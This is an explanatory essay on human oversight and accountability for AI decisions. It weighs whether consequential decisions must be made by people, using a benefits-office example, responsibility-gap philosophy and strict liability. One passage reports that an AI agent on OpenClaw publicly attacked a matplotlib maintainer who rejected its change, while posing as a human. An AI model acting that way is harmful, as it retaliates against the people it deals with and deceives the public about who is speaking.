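# Human oversight of AI: why some decisions may be reserved for people, and whether people can keep up

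## What human oversight and accountability mean

Human oversight of AI is the practice of having people monitor an AI system, judge what it does, and intervene when it goes wrong. It is needed because AI systems now do work that a person used to sign off on, such as sorting job applications, scoring borrowers, reading medical scans and drafting official letters, and they get some of it wrong. Lawmakers, companies and many writers on ethics have responded that a person must stay in charge. They usually want somebody to catch the errors and somebody to answer for them, which is accountability. The same official can do both, but an office can also meet one of these demands without meeting the other.

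In a public office that pays housing benefit, an AI system might read each application, with its payslips and tenancy papers, and draft a decision to grant or refuse it. A caseworker checks the draft before the letter goes out. Her manager has staff re-examine a sample of finished cases every month, and has set an error rate, say 3 per cent, above which the office stops using the drafts. The minister above them both decided that the office would use the system and can decide that it will stop.

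### Three acts, and when they happen

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices data protection inside the EU's own institutions, describes oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person in monitoring a system's operations, evaluating its decisions and intervening if necessary. The EDPS draws on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, in which Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe oversight as supervision by at least one natural person (a human being, as opposed to a company), typically with authority to influence the system or its effects. They exclude engineering, so a programmer who rewrites the income calculation is improving the system rather than overseeing it, even if the same programmer oversees it on other days.

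In the benefits office, the caseworker monitors by reading the drafts as they arrive, evaluates by comparing a draft with the payslips, and intervenes by turning a refusal into a grant, which is an override. If she has no power to change the drafts, she can only observe. Oversight is nominal when the person formally in charge does not affect the result, as when the caseworker could change a draft but never opens the file. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) points out that someone other than the overseer may operate the system as an ordinary user. The office could therefore treat its caseworkers as users and have a separate quality team oversee the system.

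Oversight can happen before a system goes live, while it runs, or afterwards. Before launch, the office might run the system on last year's closed cases and compare the results. The EDPS considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind, because a person can still stop an output before it takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that elapsed time matters less than whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect. Holding letters overnight for a morning check therefore counts as oversight during operation. The manager's monthly sample comes too late to stop the letters in it, and is mainly useful for correcting how the system handles the next month's cases. The office can reverse an old refusal and pay the arrears, but by then the claimant has gone weeks without rent money.

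People can also exercise control by setting limits in advance. The manager might forbid the system to draft a refusal when the income records conflict with what the applicant declared, and have those cases sent straight to a caseworker. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory oversight. They argue that it differs from ordinary design because the person keeps checking how the system behaves in use and revises the limits accordingly. The 3 per cent threshold is an example, as long as the manager can still change it.

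### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Much of the discussion uses a different vocabulary, based on the image of a loop. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the image to control engineering, where a machine's sensors feed its motors in a circuit that engineers could extend to include a human operator. It argues that decision systems contain no such circuit, because information comes in from many places and the outcome does not routinely go back to each of them. In the benefits office example, an employer supplied the payslip and a landlord supplied the tenancy agreement, but neither normally hears what the office decided.

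Even so, the terms are still used. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to achieve oversight. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds "out of the loop" for systems designed to run without human input.

The most usable account of the difference between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop" is Baum and Laux's, which is causal. When a human is in the loop, the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. When a human is on the loop, the process produces decisions by default, and the person can prevent or change them. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose a caseworker is off sick. If letters can't go out until she signs them, they pile up, and she is in the loop. If each letter goes out after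 48 hours unless she stops it, they all go out, and she is on the loop. The two arrangements could look almost identical on a screen, with the same draft and the same two buttons.

AI agents, which carry out several steps towards a goal without waiting for instructions, make the switch arrangement more common. Johann Laux said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that once a system acts on its own recommendations, the human tends to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

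A human in command sets the system's goals and limits and decides whether anyone uses it. The minister holds this position. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes it as ultimate authority over a system's objectives, and gives public policy and defence as typical settings. But the term is used loosely. The paper's example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial. If a prediction has no effect until the researcher approves it, the researcher is in the loop rather than in command.

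People also disagree about whether a human in the loop oversees anything. Baum and Laux hold that oversight is by definition corrective and comes from outside the process, so a caseworker whose signature the process needs is, in that role, part of the process rather than its overseer. They allow that the same person can hold both roles, but warn that running a process may make her lose the critical distance needed to oversee it. The warning seems right, but the definition is narrower than common usage. It awkwardly excludes a caseworker who reads every file closely and rejects bad drafts, even though she performs all three acts of oversight, whatever the office's software does in her absence. In the wider and more usual sense she is an overseer, whether or not she is a good one.

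### The system's outputs and the decisions about the system

"Human oversight" can mean overseeing an AI system's individual outputs or overseeing the system itself. When the caseworker checks the draft for one applicant, that is output review. The manager and the minister decide what error rate is tolerable, which cases the system may handle, whether the office should use it at all, and when it must stop. These are AI governance decisions, which people make about an AI system, as distinct from the decisions the system makes in its work.

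Reviewing a system's outputs and making the governance decision about whether to use it require different information and authority. Suppose the system treats irregular earnings badly, so that it underpays nearly everyone with seasonal work. A diligent caseworker corrects the cases on her own desk, but she may never learn that her colleagues see the same error, and she has no authority to halt the system if she does. The minister has that authority but will never open a case file, and needs different information: error rates for different groups of claimants, the cost of the alternatives, and what the office would do on the day after switching the system off. The public therefore can't learn much from good output review about whether anyone made the governance decision well. A minister can also have excellent reasons for adopting a system whose drafts nobody then reads.

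In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual standardised school-leaving grades with an algorithm that relied on each school's past results, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS cites the episode as an example of oversight without authority, because Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. A reviewer checking the grades one at a time would not have had that power either. The dispute was over the choice to tie a student's grade to the school's history, and only someone with authority over the whole scheme could change that.

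An office of this sort might send thousands of letters a month, while the minister decides whether to keep the system perhaps once a year. Even if people cannot keep up with the letters, they may still be able to keep up with the yearly decision.

### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

In everyday speech, "accountable" is a term of praise, close to "responsible" or "open". Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can call an official to account. The mechanism is easier to check for. A benefits office may have conscientious staff but lack the mechanism, because nobody is entitled to question them.

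Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, had defined the mechanism three years earlier as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

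Account-giving has three stages. Suppose an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, takes up the case of a claimant whom the office wrongly refused. The office must first supply information about what the system drafted, what the caseworker did with it, and why. In the discussion that follows, the ombudsman can ask whether the explanation is adequate and whether the office should have been working that way. Finally, the ombudsman reaches a judgement, which may lead to consequences such as a minister's resignation or bad publicity. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because it distinguishes being called to account from giving out information voluntarily. He chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" partly because many ombudsmen obtain redress without being able to punish anyone.

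In a parliamentary system these relations form a chain. The caseworker answers to the manager, who answers through the department to the minister. The minister answers to parliament, and members of parliament answer to the voters. Everyone between the caseworker and the voters is both an actor, who answers to the next level up, and a forum, to which the level below answers.

The definition also shows how accountability differs from oversight. The manager's halt threshold is a means of control because it directs what happens next. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several, and as essentially retrospective, though officials who expect awkward questions often change their conduct beforehand. The threshold becomes a matter of accountability when someone entitled to ask why it is 3 per cent and not 1 puts that question to the manager, and can act on a poor answer. Publishing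 the error rate on a website would not be enough, because transparency alone does not involve scrutiny by a particular forum.

### Cause, blame, liability and answerability

People confuse accountability with four related ideas, and one mistaken refusal letter is enough to show how they differ. An AI system reads a one-off redundancy payment as a monthly salary and drafts a letter refusing a claim. A caseworker signs it. The claimant misses two months' rent before an appeal overturns the refusal.

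Causal responsibility is the broadest of these ideas. The system's misreading, the caseworker's signature, the manager's choice of threshold and the employer's confusing payslip all helped cause the harm. The employer is causally responsible even though it may have done nothing wrong and owes nobody an explanation.

A person can help cause a bad outcome without deserving much blame for it. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a common view that people are morally responsible for a bad outcome only if their actions led to it and they understood the situation well enough. Sterz and colleagues add that they must have had a degree of control over their own actions. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me*, people oversaw a drone that crashed, and those given no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. This is evidence of how overseers see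 their own part, but it does not settle who deserved blame. Still, it fits the case of a caseworker with ninety seconds per file and no payslip on her screen, who helped cause a refusal and deserves little blame for it but may be blamed anyway. On the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Laux recalled Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone", in which a front-line worker absorbs the blame for a failure of the technology, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

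Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it can exist without personal fault. The office may owe the claimant money even if every employee followed the rules. Bovens notes that when a case is brought against an organisation as a whole, the court does not have to work out which official did what. The office can also discharge its liability by paying a settlement without explaining its decision, in which case the claimant still does not know why she lost her rent money.

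She lacks answerability, which means giving reasons on request. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* treats answerability as the first step in the accountability relation and consequences as the last. A manager who fully explains the error to a residents' meeting has been answerable. Whether that amounts to accountability depends on what the meeting can do next, though the distinction is not always clear because public embarrassment can count as a consequence.

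These distinctions matter for the supposed responsibility gap, where an AI system does harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Even if no individual deserved blame for the refusal, the office could still owe compensation, and the minister could owe parliament an account.

### The 1979 slide

The popular version of the idea appears in a photograph of a typed page, said to come from 1979 IBM training material. The page reads "A computer can never be held accountable", and therefore a computer must never make a management decision. People share the photograph widely in arguments about AI, usually as proof that the industry understood the problem decades ago.

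The page may well be genuine, but the only evidence for its date and origin is one person's word and a photograph. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traced the image to a February 2017 Twitter post by @bumblebike, who later confirmed that it came from internal training in 1979. *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (Book and Sword, 2023) had already given the same account and dated the post to 17 February. According to a correspondent of Willison's, somebody found the page among their father's work papers. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding it, but this proves little because branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), an article on IBM's website, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" but gives no further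 source.

In Bovens's terms, the slide's first sentence means that a computer cannot be the actor in an accountability relation. Recent writers broadly agree. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) note that AI systems lack the legal personhood to be real actors, and propose treating them as "proxy actors" whose stated reasons auditors can examine. Their experiments also show why those reasons cannot replace a person's account. Retraining three models on norm-breaking examples shifted their justifications from safety towards self-interest, and changing the instructions could suppress this pattern or bring it out, so whoever chose the training data and instructions had shaped the justifications. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) has the forum question a responsible party, such as a developer, a company or a policymaker, about the AI.

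The slide's conclusion is harder to apply, because it is unclear which decisions in the benefits office count as "management decisions". The term plainly covers the minister's choice to use the system, and probably the manager's choice of threshold. It is much less clear whether it covers refusing one applicant housing benefit.

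## The argument from accountability, premise by premise

The 1979 slide goes straight from a remark about computers to a rule about decisions. Filling in the missing steps gives an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. An institution should make consequential decisions only where a forum can hold someone to account for them.
2. A forum cannot hold an AI system to account, because no sanction matters to the system and it cannot answer to a forum in its own right.
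3. A forum can hold a person to account only for what that person decides or controls.
4. So people must make or control such decisions.

The conclusion follows only if the words keep the same meaning throughout, but "control" and "hold to account" tend to shift in meaning. A caseworker controls a single refusal of housing benefit if she can reverse it. The minister controls every refusal in a looser sense, by being able to switch the system off. If only the caseworker's kind of control counts, the argument supports having a person at every output, but it supports far less if the minister's kind is enough. "Hold to account" can mean blaming people, making them pay compensation or making them explain. Premise 3 is much more plausible for blame than for payment or explanation.

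### The responsibility gap

When an ordinary machine causes harm, people have a rule of thumb for who is responsible. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues illustrate it with a car in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). The manufacturer may be at fault if the brakes fail because the factory fitted them badly, but the driver is responsible if the car works as designed. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines break this rule, because their behaviour depends on what they have learned and neither maker nor user can predict it. Matthias thought it unjust to hold people responsible for what they could neither predict nor control, and called the result a responsibility gap.

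*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) quotes one of Matthias's examples, a system that learns to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. Its builders have made missed cancers very unlikely but have taken less care over false alarms, which can cause a healthy patient great financial and emotional trouble. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If a weapon picks its own targets, perhaps neither the soldiers who sent it nor the engineers who built it are fully responsible for whom it kills. Sparrow called for a ban on such weapons partly for this reason. This part of his case uses premise 3 to establish the gap in responsibility and premise 1 to conclude that the weapons should be prohibited.

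A third philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, defines the gap more exactly, as Da Silva reports. There is a gap if something with at least minimal agency does a thing, nobody is responsible for it, and a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible. The last condition explains why even a destructive flood leaves no gap. In the benefits office, a caseworker who misread a redundancy payment as a monthly salary would have to answer for the refusal. If the system makes the same mistake and nobody has to answer for the refusal, there seems to be a gap.

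Da Silva adds that a gap is a shortfall in responsibility and can exist even when someone is at fault. In most of the standard cases, somebody is responsible for something, but less responsible than people feel the harm calls for, so finding one careless engineer doesn't automatically close the gap.

### Whether the gap exists, and whether it matters

Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. Peter Königs (2022) calls it a "philosophical mirage". According to Da Silva's summary, Königs holds that AI systems are not autonomous enough to do harm independently of the people around them, so the harm comes from reckless or malicious developers or users.

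*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, challenges the control requirement more directly. It argues that the three traditional conditions for moral responsibility are enough: a causal part in the outcome, relevant knowledge and the ability to decide. Matthias and Sparrow add a fourth, control over events once they are under way. The chapter's counterexample is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver has no control of the car at that moment, but knew that a seizure was possible, weighed the risk and chose to drive, and that seems enough for responsibility. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon is in a similar position, because the commander can't say which civilian it might kill but knows that such weapons can kill civilians.

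The example shows that responsibility doesn't require control at the moment of harm. But it is persuasive partly because the driver seems to have done something wrong by driving at all. Suppose the benefits office tests its system thoroughly, finds that it makes fewer mistakes than the staff did, and adopts it knowing that about 3 drafts in 100 will be wrong. The manager meets all three traditional conditions for responsibility, yet it would be odd to blame her for each wrong draft. The chapter also concedes that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred.

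Another reply is that such gaps existed before AI. After the cross-Channel ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, an inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to receive what seemed an appropriate penalty. The philosopher Philip Pettit treats this as a shortfall in responsibility. According to the handbook chapter, however, several people were responsible for the sinking, and the difficulty was working out who was responsible for what, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

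In another of Pettit's examples, which is harder to explain away, three employees who own a firm must decide whether to cut everyone's pay to fund safety measures. They will do so only if a majority says yes on each of three separate issues. Each member votes no on a different issue, so every issue passes two to one and the pay cut goes through, although all three opposed it. Each can truthfully tell an aggrieved colleague that they were against it. If committees can produce gaps without computers, a gap alone is a weak reason to single out AI, unless AI makes gaps much more frequent or much harder to repair.

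Finally, some gaps may be harmless. John Danaher argues, in work that Da Silva discusses, that some choices are tragic because every option harms somebody, and that handing them to a machine can spare people a burden even if nobody is then responsible. The handbook chapter reaches a similar view, arguing that the purposes of holding people responsible can sometimes be served by other means. One purpose is to prevent a repetition, but if a recruitment algorithm ignores women's cover letters, a programmer may be able to fix it without anyone being punished. Another is to affirm the victim's worth, which a funeral can also do.

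These points weaken the case for needing a culprit, but they do less to weaken premise 1, which requires somebody who can explain the decision and face consequences. Repairing the software doesn't help the claimant who has already lost two months' rent, or tell her why the office refused her. Premise 1 probably isn't an absolute rule, since people accept some risk that committees and ferries will cause harm for which nobody answers. But it is a reasonable demand to make of a public office with power over someone's income.

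### Too many people to answer

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that when AI causes harm, too many people are responsible rather than too few. The argument concerns answerability rather than blame. According to Kiener, a person is morally answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Kiener borrows a test case from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver takes every care but, through bad luck, runs over a child. The parents may ask the driver what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. If he dismissed the death as nothing to do with him, he would add disrespect to the harm. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what people owe one another after an accident, but says that the argument is not conclusive.

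David Shoemaker, whose account of answerability is better known, disagrees about the driver. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. The driver endorses no reason for hitting a child and has no cause to drive differently in future, so he has nothing to answer for. This dispute matters less for AI, because an office that adopts a system has made a judgement about which system to buy and what error rate to accept. It can also revise that judgement, so it would have plenty to explain even on Shoemaker's view.

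Kiener then replaces the lorry with a self-driving car. Carol wrote software that speeds the car up on a clear road, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear conditions. Dan, who owns the car, fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car accelerates in fog, skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Philosophers can disagree about how much each person contributed. If causing something means supplying the energy for it, Carol and Dan each did less than someone who could have caused the crash single-handed. If it means making a difference, each did more, because removing either contribution would have prevented the crash. Kiener argues that how much each contributed affects whom the victims should ask first and how pressing the duty to answer is, but not whether Carol and Dan are answerable, because a person either is answerable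 or isn't.

There is an exception for faults that never take effect. If Dan's settings caused the crash, Carol is not answerable for it, even if a fault in her backup system would have caused it a moment later. Even with that exception, many people could be answerable for one mistaken refusal letter, including the engineers, the testers, the manager who set the threshold and the caseworker who signed.

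Kiener accepts that this abundance is hard to deal with in practice, and the difficulty is serious. Each of those people can describe a small part of what happened, but perhaps none can explain the refusal. The claimant would learn almost nothing from six sincere statements that everyone did their best. She needs one person or office with a duty to gather what each person knows and give her a single account.

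Such a person could volunteer. According to Da Silva, Kiener has also proposed that people can take responsibility after the fact, even where they would not otherwise have had it. This can't work for blame, because a chief executive who did something wrong was already blameworthy, so there was no gap to fill, and one who did nothing wrong can't become blameworthy by announcing it. Taking on a duty to explain makes more sense, although Da Silva notes that philosophers disagree about who may do it and when. It's also possible that nobody will volunteer, so an institution would do better to attach the duty to a particular post in advance.

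Premise 3 therefore holds for blame but fails, at least as a general rule, for answerability. People can owe an explanation for harm they could not have prevented at the time, provided they contributed to it and had a duty to guard against it.

### Could the AI system answer for itself?

Premise 2 is the slide's own claim, and many people who work on AI find it obvious. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 papers and analysed interviews with 27 AI professionals to find conditions under which nobody can achieve accountability for an AI system. Two of their nine categories directly concern the premise. "Sanction incapacity" means that nobody can meaningfully penalise the system, for example by suing, fining or imprisoning it. "Moral incapacity" means that the system can't understand a penalty or care about it. They think the first follows from the second, because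 a penalty would have no effect on such a system. One interviewee compared the system to a dog that bites someone, in which case the victim sues the owner.

Interviews like these are good evidence of what professionals believe but weak evidence of what is possible. Some interviewees asserted without giving a reason that nobody could sanction an AI system, a theme the researchers did not find in the literature they reviewed. The two incapacities also differ in kind. A lack of legal personhood is a fact about current law, which a parliament could change. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues define unaccountability relative to a particular arrangement of people, systems and institutions, so a different arrangement might remove it.

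It is also unclear whether a sanction can work only on something with a mind. A company feels no remorse and can't go to prison, but companies change their behaviour when courts fine them. The usual explanation is that a fine reaches people who mind losing money. Leibo and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think something similar could work for AI agents. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies assign for practical purposes and can separate. On this view, an AI agent could be sued and sign contracts without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

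Leibo and colleagues' main precedent is maritime law, which allows a claimant to sue a ship itself because ships can do enormous damage and their owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court can arrest the ship and, if the owner doesn't appear and settle the claim, sell it to pay the judgment. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then does harm, a court could seize its funds or halt its software in the same way. They also cite the Roman *peculium*, a fund that slave owners granted to slaves for doing business, and suggest that an AI agent might have to hold registered capital or insurance.

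On whether a sanction would matter to the agent, they note that penalties can deter, satisfy a desire for justice, take a faulty system out of use, and correct its behaviour. Perhaps only some of these functions require an agent that minds being penalised. An agent that acts to preserve its assets could respond to the threat of losing them, whether or not it feels anything. Kun gets a similar result without giving the AI personhood. The forum sanctions the responsible party, who minds the sanction and then updates the AI system.

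Personhood has practical problems, some of which Leibo and colleagues raise themselves. A person can't easily shed a body or a reputation, but a sanctioned agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials. Leibo and colleagues discuss registration schemes that would tie each agent to a lasting identity or to supervisors who must vouch for it. The *peculium* also capped the owner's liability at the value of the fund, which ought to worry anyone an AI agent might harm. If a company gives its agent £10,000 and the agent does £1 million of damage, separate personhood could leave the victim with £10,000 and protect the company from accountability.

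Leibo and colleagues reply that simply requiring an owner or guardian will fail when nobody can find one. In one case, nobody could identify the operator of an AI agent for more than a week. The agent, which ran on the open-source software OpenClaw, had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him. It used a human-seeming identity, with a blog and social media account. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues treat the agent as the only visible actor in the case. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

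If the agent had been a legal person, the maintainer could have sued it, but he would still have had no account of why somebody had set it loose, under what instructions, and whether that person would do it again. Arresting a ship is likewise a way of getting paid or of forcing the owner to appear. Premise 2 is thus too strong if it means that no penalty could ever affect an AI system, but it still holds for answering to a forum. Even a well-designed AI legal person would mostly provide money for claims and a way to shut the system down, and somebody else would have to explain why it was running.

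### An impossibility theorem

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) try to describe the responsibility gap mathematically. They model groups of people and AI agents who influence one another, and conclude that beyond a certain level of AI autonomy, no scheme can fairly divide responsibility for the results.

The argument uses two measures of an AI agent's autonomy, each ranging from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy, αX, is the probability that the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy, αE, is the fraction of the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains once the supervisor's beliefs are known. The agent's compound autonomy is the product of the two. Λ is the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents that belong to feedback loops with people.

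A scheme gives each participant i a share of responsibility, ρᵢ(o), for a type of outcome o. The causal effect of i's action, CEᵢ(o), is how much the action changes the probability of o. Participant i's foresight, κᵢ(o), is the probability of o given i's action and everything i knew at the time. Tibebu and Shemtaga require a legitimate scheme to satisfy four axioms for every type of outcome.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
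|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Only those who helped cause an outcome bear responsibility for it | ρᵢ(o) > 0 ⇒ CEᵢ(o) > 0 |
| Foreseeability Bound | Nobody's share exceeds their foresight | ρᵢ(o) ≤ κᵢ(o) for every i |
| Non-Vacuity | At least one participant has a share of some minimum size τ | ρᵢ(o) ≥ τ for some i, with τ > 0 |
| Completeness | The shares add up to the whole | Σᵢ ρᵢ(o) = 1 |

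The proof concerns a feedback loop of n participants that includes at least one person and one AI agent. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on what happens inside the loop, so by Attributability nobody outside it can bear any responsibility for them. They add a lemma that no member of the loop can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because part of what the AI agents do is hidden from everyone else. By the Foreseeability Bound, no member's share of responsibility can exceed 1 − Λ either, so the n shares can total at most n(1 − Λ). But Completeness requires them to add up to 1. If n(1 − Λ) is less than 1, or equivalently Λ > 1 − 1/n, no scheme for assigning responsibility can meet all these conditions. The threshold 1 − 1/n is called the "accountability horizon", and the smallest loop in the group sets it. The contradiction doesn't depend on Non-Vacuity.

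Suppose a caseworker and an AI system form a loop of two, because the system adapts to her corrections as she makes them. The horizon is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. If both of the system's autonomy measures are 0.8, Λ is 0.64. Neither party's share can exceed 0.36, so the two shares come to 0.72 at most, and at least 28 per cent of the responsibility belongs to nobody. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, an audit or an oversight board can't help unless it reduces the system's autonomy.

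Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples are mostly below the horizon. In a hospital where two AI models and a doctor form a loop, Λ is 0.175 and the horizon is about 0.667. A group of trading agents comes close to the horizon, with Λ at 0.621, and raising their autonomy until Λ reaches 0.700 leaves a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. The numbers are invented, and the 3,000 groups they simulated test only whether the model behaves consistently. If officials review AI outputs and the system doesn't react to the officials within the same round of decisions, as in an ordinary benefits office, there is no loop and the theorem doesn't apply, however autonomous the system is.

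A critic would most naturally reject Completeness. The axiom treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide, a view that Kiener, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, rejects. If two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment and either bullet would have killed, each is fully responsible for the death. Kiener wasn't writing about the theorem, but if several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm, there is no reason for the shares to add up to 1 and no leftover portion. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend Completeness by appealing to joint and several liability. Under that legal rule, each defendant can be liable for the whole of an indivisible harm, which fits Kiener's view better than theirs. They also consider requiring only that the shares reach some lower total, which moves the horizon without removing it, but this still assumes that responsibility comes in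 portions.

The Foreseeability Bound is equally open to objection. If a drunk driver has a 1 per cent chance of killing someone on the way home, and does, the axiom caps the driver's responsibility at 1 per cent. Nobody else is likely to have foreseen the death with much confidence either, so the shares can't add up to 1, and the axioms conflict even though no AI is involved. The same problem arises for most accidents, because most are unlikely beforehand. It also undermines Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that a legitimate scheme always exists below the horizon, because their proof assumes that the participants' foresight adds up to at least 1. They base the bound partly on legal writing about scaling liability to the probability that a defendant caused the harm. But that probability is judged after the harm has happened, and it can be close to 1 even when the harm was very hard to foresee.

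The proof also has a gap. The lemma uses how little people know about the AI agents' actions to bound how confidently they can predict the outcome, but some outcomes are likely whatever the agents do. If a trading desk makes at least one losing trade on 95 days out of 100, anyone who knows this can predict a losing trade tomorrow with 95 per cent confidence, without knowing anything about the software. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes a term for how likely the outcome is anyway, but the final bound leaves it out.

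Even a repaired theorem would be hard to use in support of the slide, because its shares of responsibility go to AI agents as well as people. In the hospital loop, if the doctor and the two models had equal foresight, one of the schemes that Tibebu and Shemtaga count as legitimate would give two-thirds of the responsibility to the models. Anyone who accepts premise 2 has to reject that scheme. The theorem also covers only individual participants, and Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest that assigning responsibility to coalitions may avoid the impossibility. The modelling does show that when a person and an adaptive system keep adjusting to each other, it can be very hard to say afterwards who contributed what. A legislator could respond by deciding beforehand who will answer for the result.

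### Strict liability without review

The law can decide this in advance through strict liability, or liability without fault. Kiener contrasts this with strict answerability, under which the careful lorry driver can escape blame by showing that he took care, whereas under strict liability evidence of care makes no difference. The philosopher Christian List has proposed applying strict liability to AI. According to Da Silva, List holds that if an AI system can't meet the conditions for responsibility, the law can, as a second-best solution, require someone else to accept strict liability for the harm it does.

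This is the strongest objection to the argument from accountability, because it seems to deliver what people want from accountability without anyone looking at an output. Suppose the benefits office sends 10,000 decisions a month, 3 per cent are wrong, and each error costs a claimant £900 on average. If the office must compensate every affected claimant in full, it pays £270,000 a month. The claimants get their money, and the office has a reason to reduce errors. Unlike a court trying to reconstruct what a caseworker knew, the office can choose the cheapest way to reduce them. It might improve the system, narrow the range of cases the system handles, or stop using it.

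Human review then becomes one option among several. If checking each file costs £5, checking all of them costs £50,000 a month. Reviewers who catch half the errors save the office £135,000, so it should hire them. Reviewers who catch a tenth save it £27,000, so the office should spend the money elsewhere. On this view, the need to hold someone to account doesn't settle whether a person should read every draft, because the answer depends on how well people catch the errors, which has to be tested by experiment.

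Leibo and colleagues point out that an owner may escape responsibility by arguing that it neither controlled nor foresaw what its AI system did. Strict liability rules out that defence. Holding the organisation liable also does not require anyone to pretend that a hurried caseworker was in control.

The objection has limits. The calculation holds only if wronged claimants find out and complain, and people who need rent money may do neither. Money cannot repair some harms, and a payment does not give the claimant an explanation. A public office pays with taxpayers' money, so the cost may not trouble the people who chose the system. An anonymous operator, like the one behind the OpenClaw agent, pays nothing until somebody finds it. And as Da Silva observes, making someone pay can leave the moral gap open, because the person paying may not be the one responsible.

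Most of these limits call for further duties on the organisation. It might have to keep records, look for errors that nobody has reported, carry insurance, register as the system's operator, and explain a decision when a claimant or an ombudsman asks. A person has to answer for those duties, since a forum needs someone to question. But that person can use the records to investigate a refusal after a complaint, without having read the draft before it went out. A forum may most need an explanation that no caseworker could give, of why the office thought this system good enough to use on these claimants. There may be other reasons to want a human to make the decision, such as respect for the claimant's dignity, but they don't come from accountability.

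The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its defenders usually draw. For every AI system that makes consequential decisions, there should be an identifiable person or body that chose to use it, can change its limits or stop it, and must answer to a forum for what the system does. This is control in the minister's sense, and it fits the part of premise 3 that survives. The argument doesn't show that a person must review every output. Accountability justifies the rule on the 1979 slide if "management decision" means the choice to put the system to work, but not, on its own, if the term also covers each refusal of housing benefit.

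## Other reasons for keeping a human decision-maker

If accountability only requires somebody to answer for an AI system, an office could let the system make the individual decisions. Many people would still want a human to make them. Some believe that a person would decide better, because people notice things that software misses, and improvements in the software may eventually change their minds. Others care about who decides, and would want a human even if the software decided better.

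Suppose a country introduces a system that sentences convicted burglars. Years of testing have shown that it predicts reoffending more accurately than any judge. It is also more consistent than any judge, giving the same sentence in every town to burglars with the same record who commit the same crime. Anyone who thinks the system has made an error can appeal. A supporter of human judges then has to explain what a judge would add.

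### Catching what the system misses

Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman applying for federal housing assistance, and she didn't get the assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

People can also cope with situations that a system's designers never imagined. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, gives the example of self-driving cars, which have struggled with kangaroos. A good human driver might improvise a response to a kangaroo. But kangaroos are rare on most roads, and a car that handles them badly could still be safer overall than a human driver.

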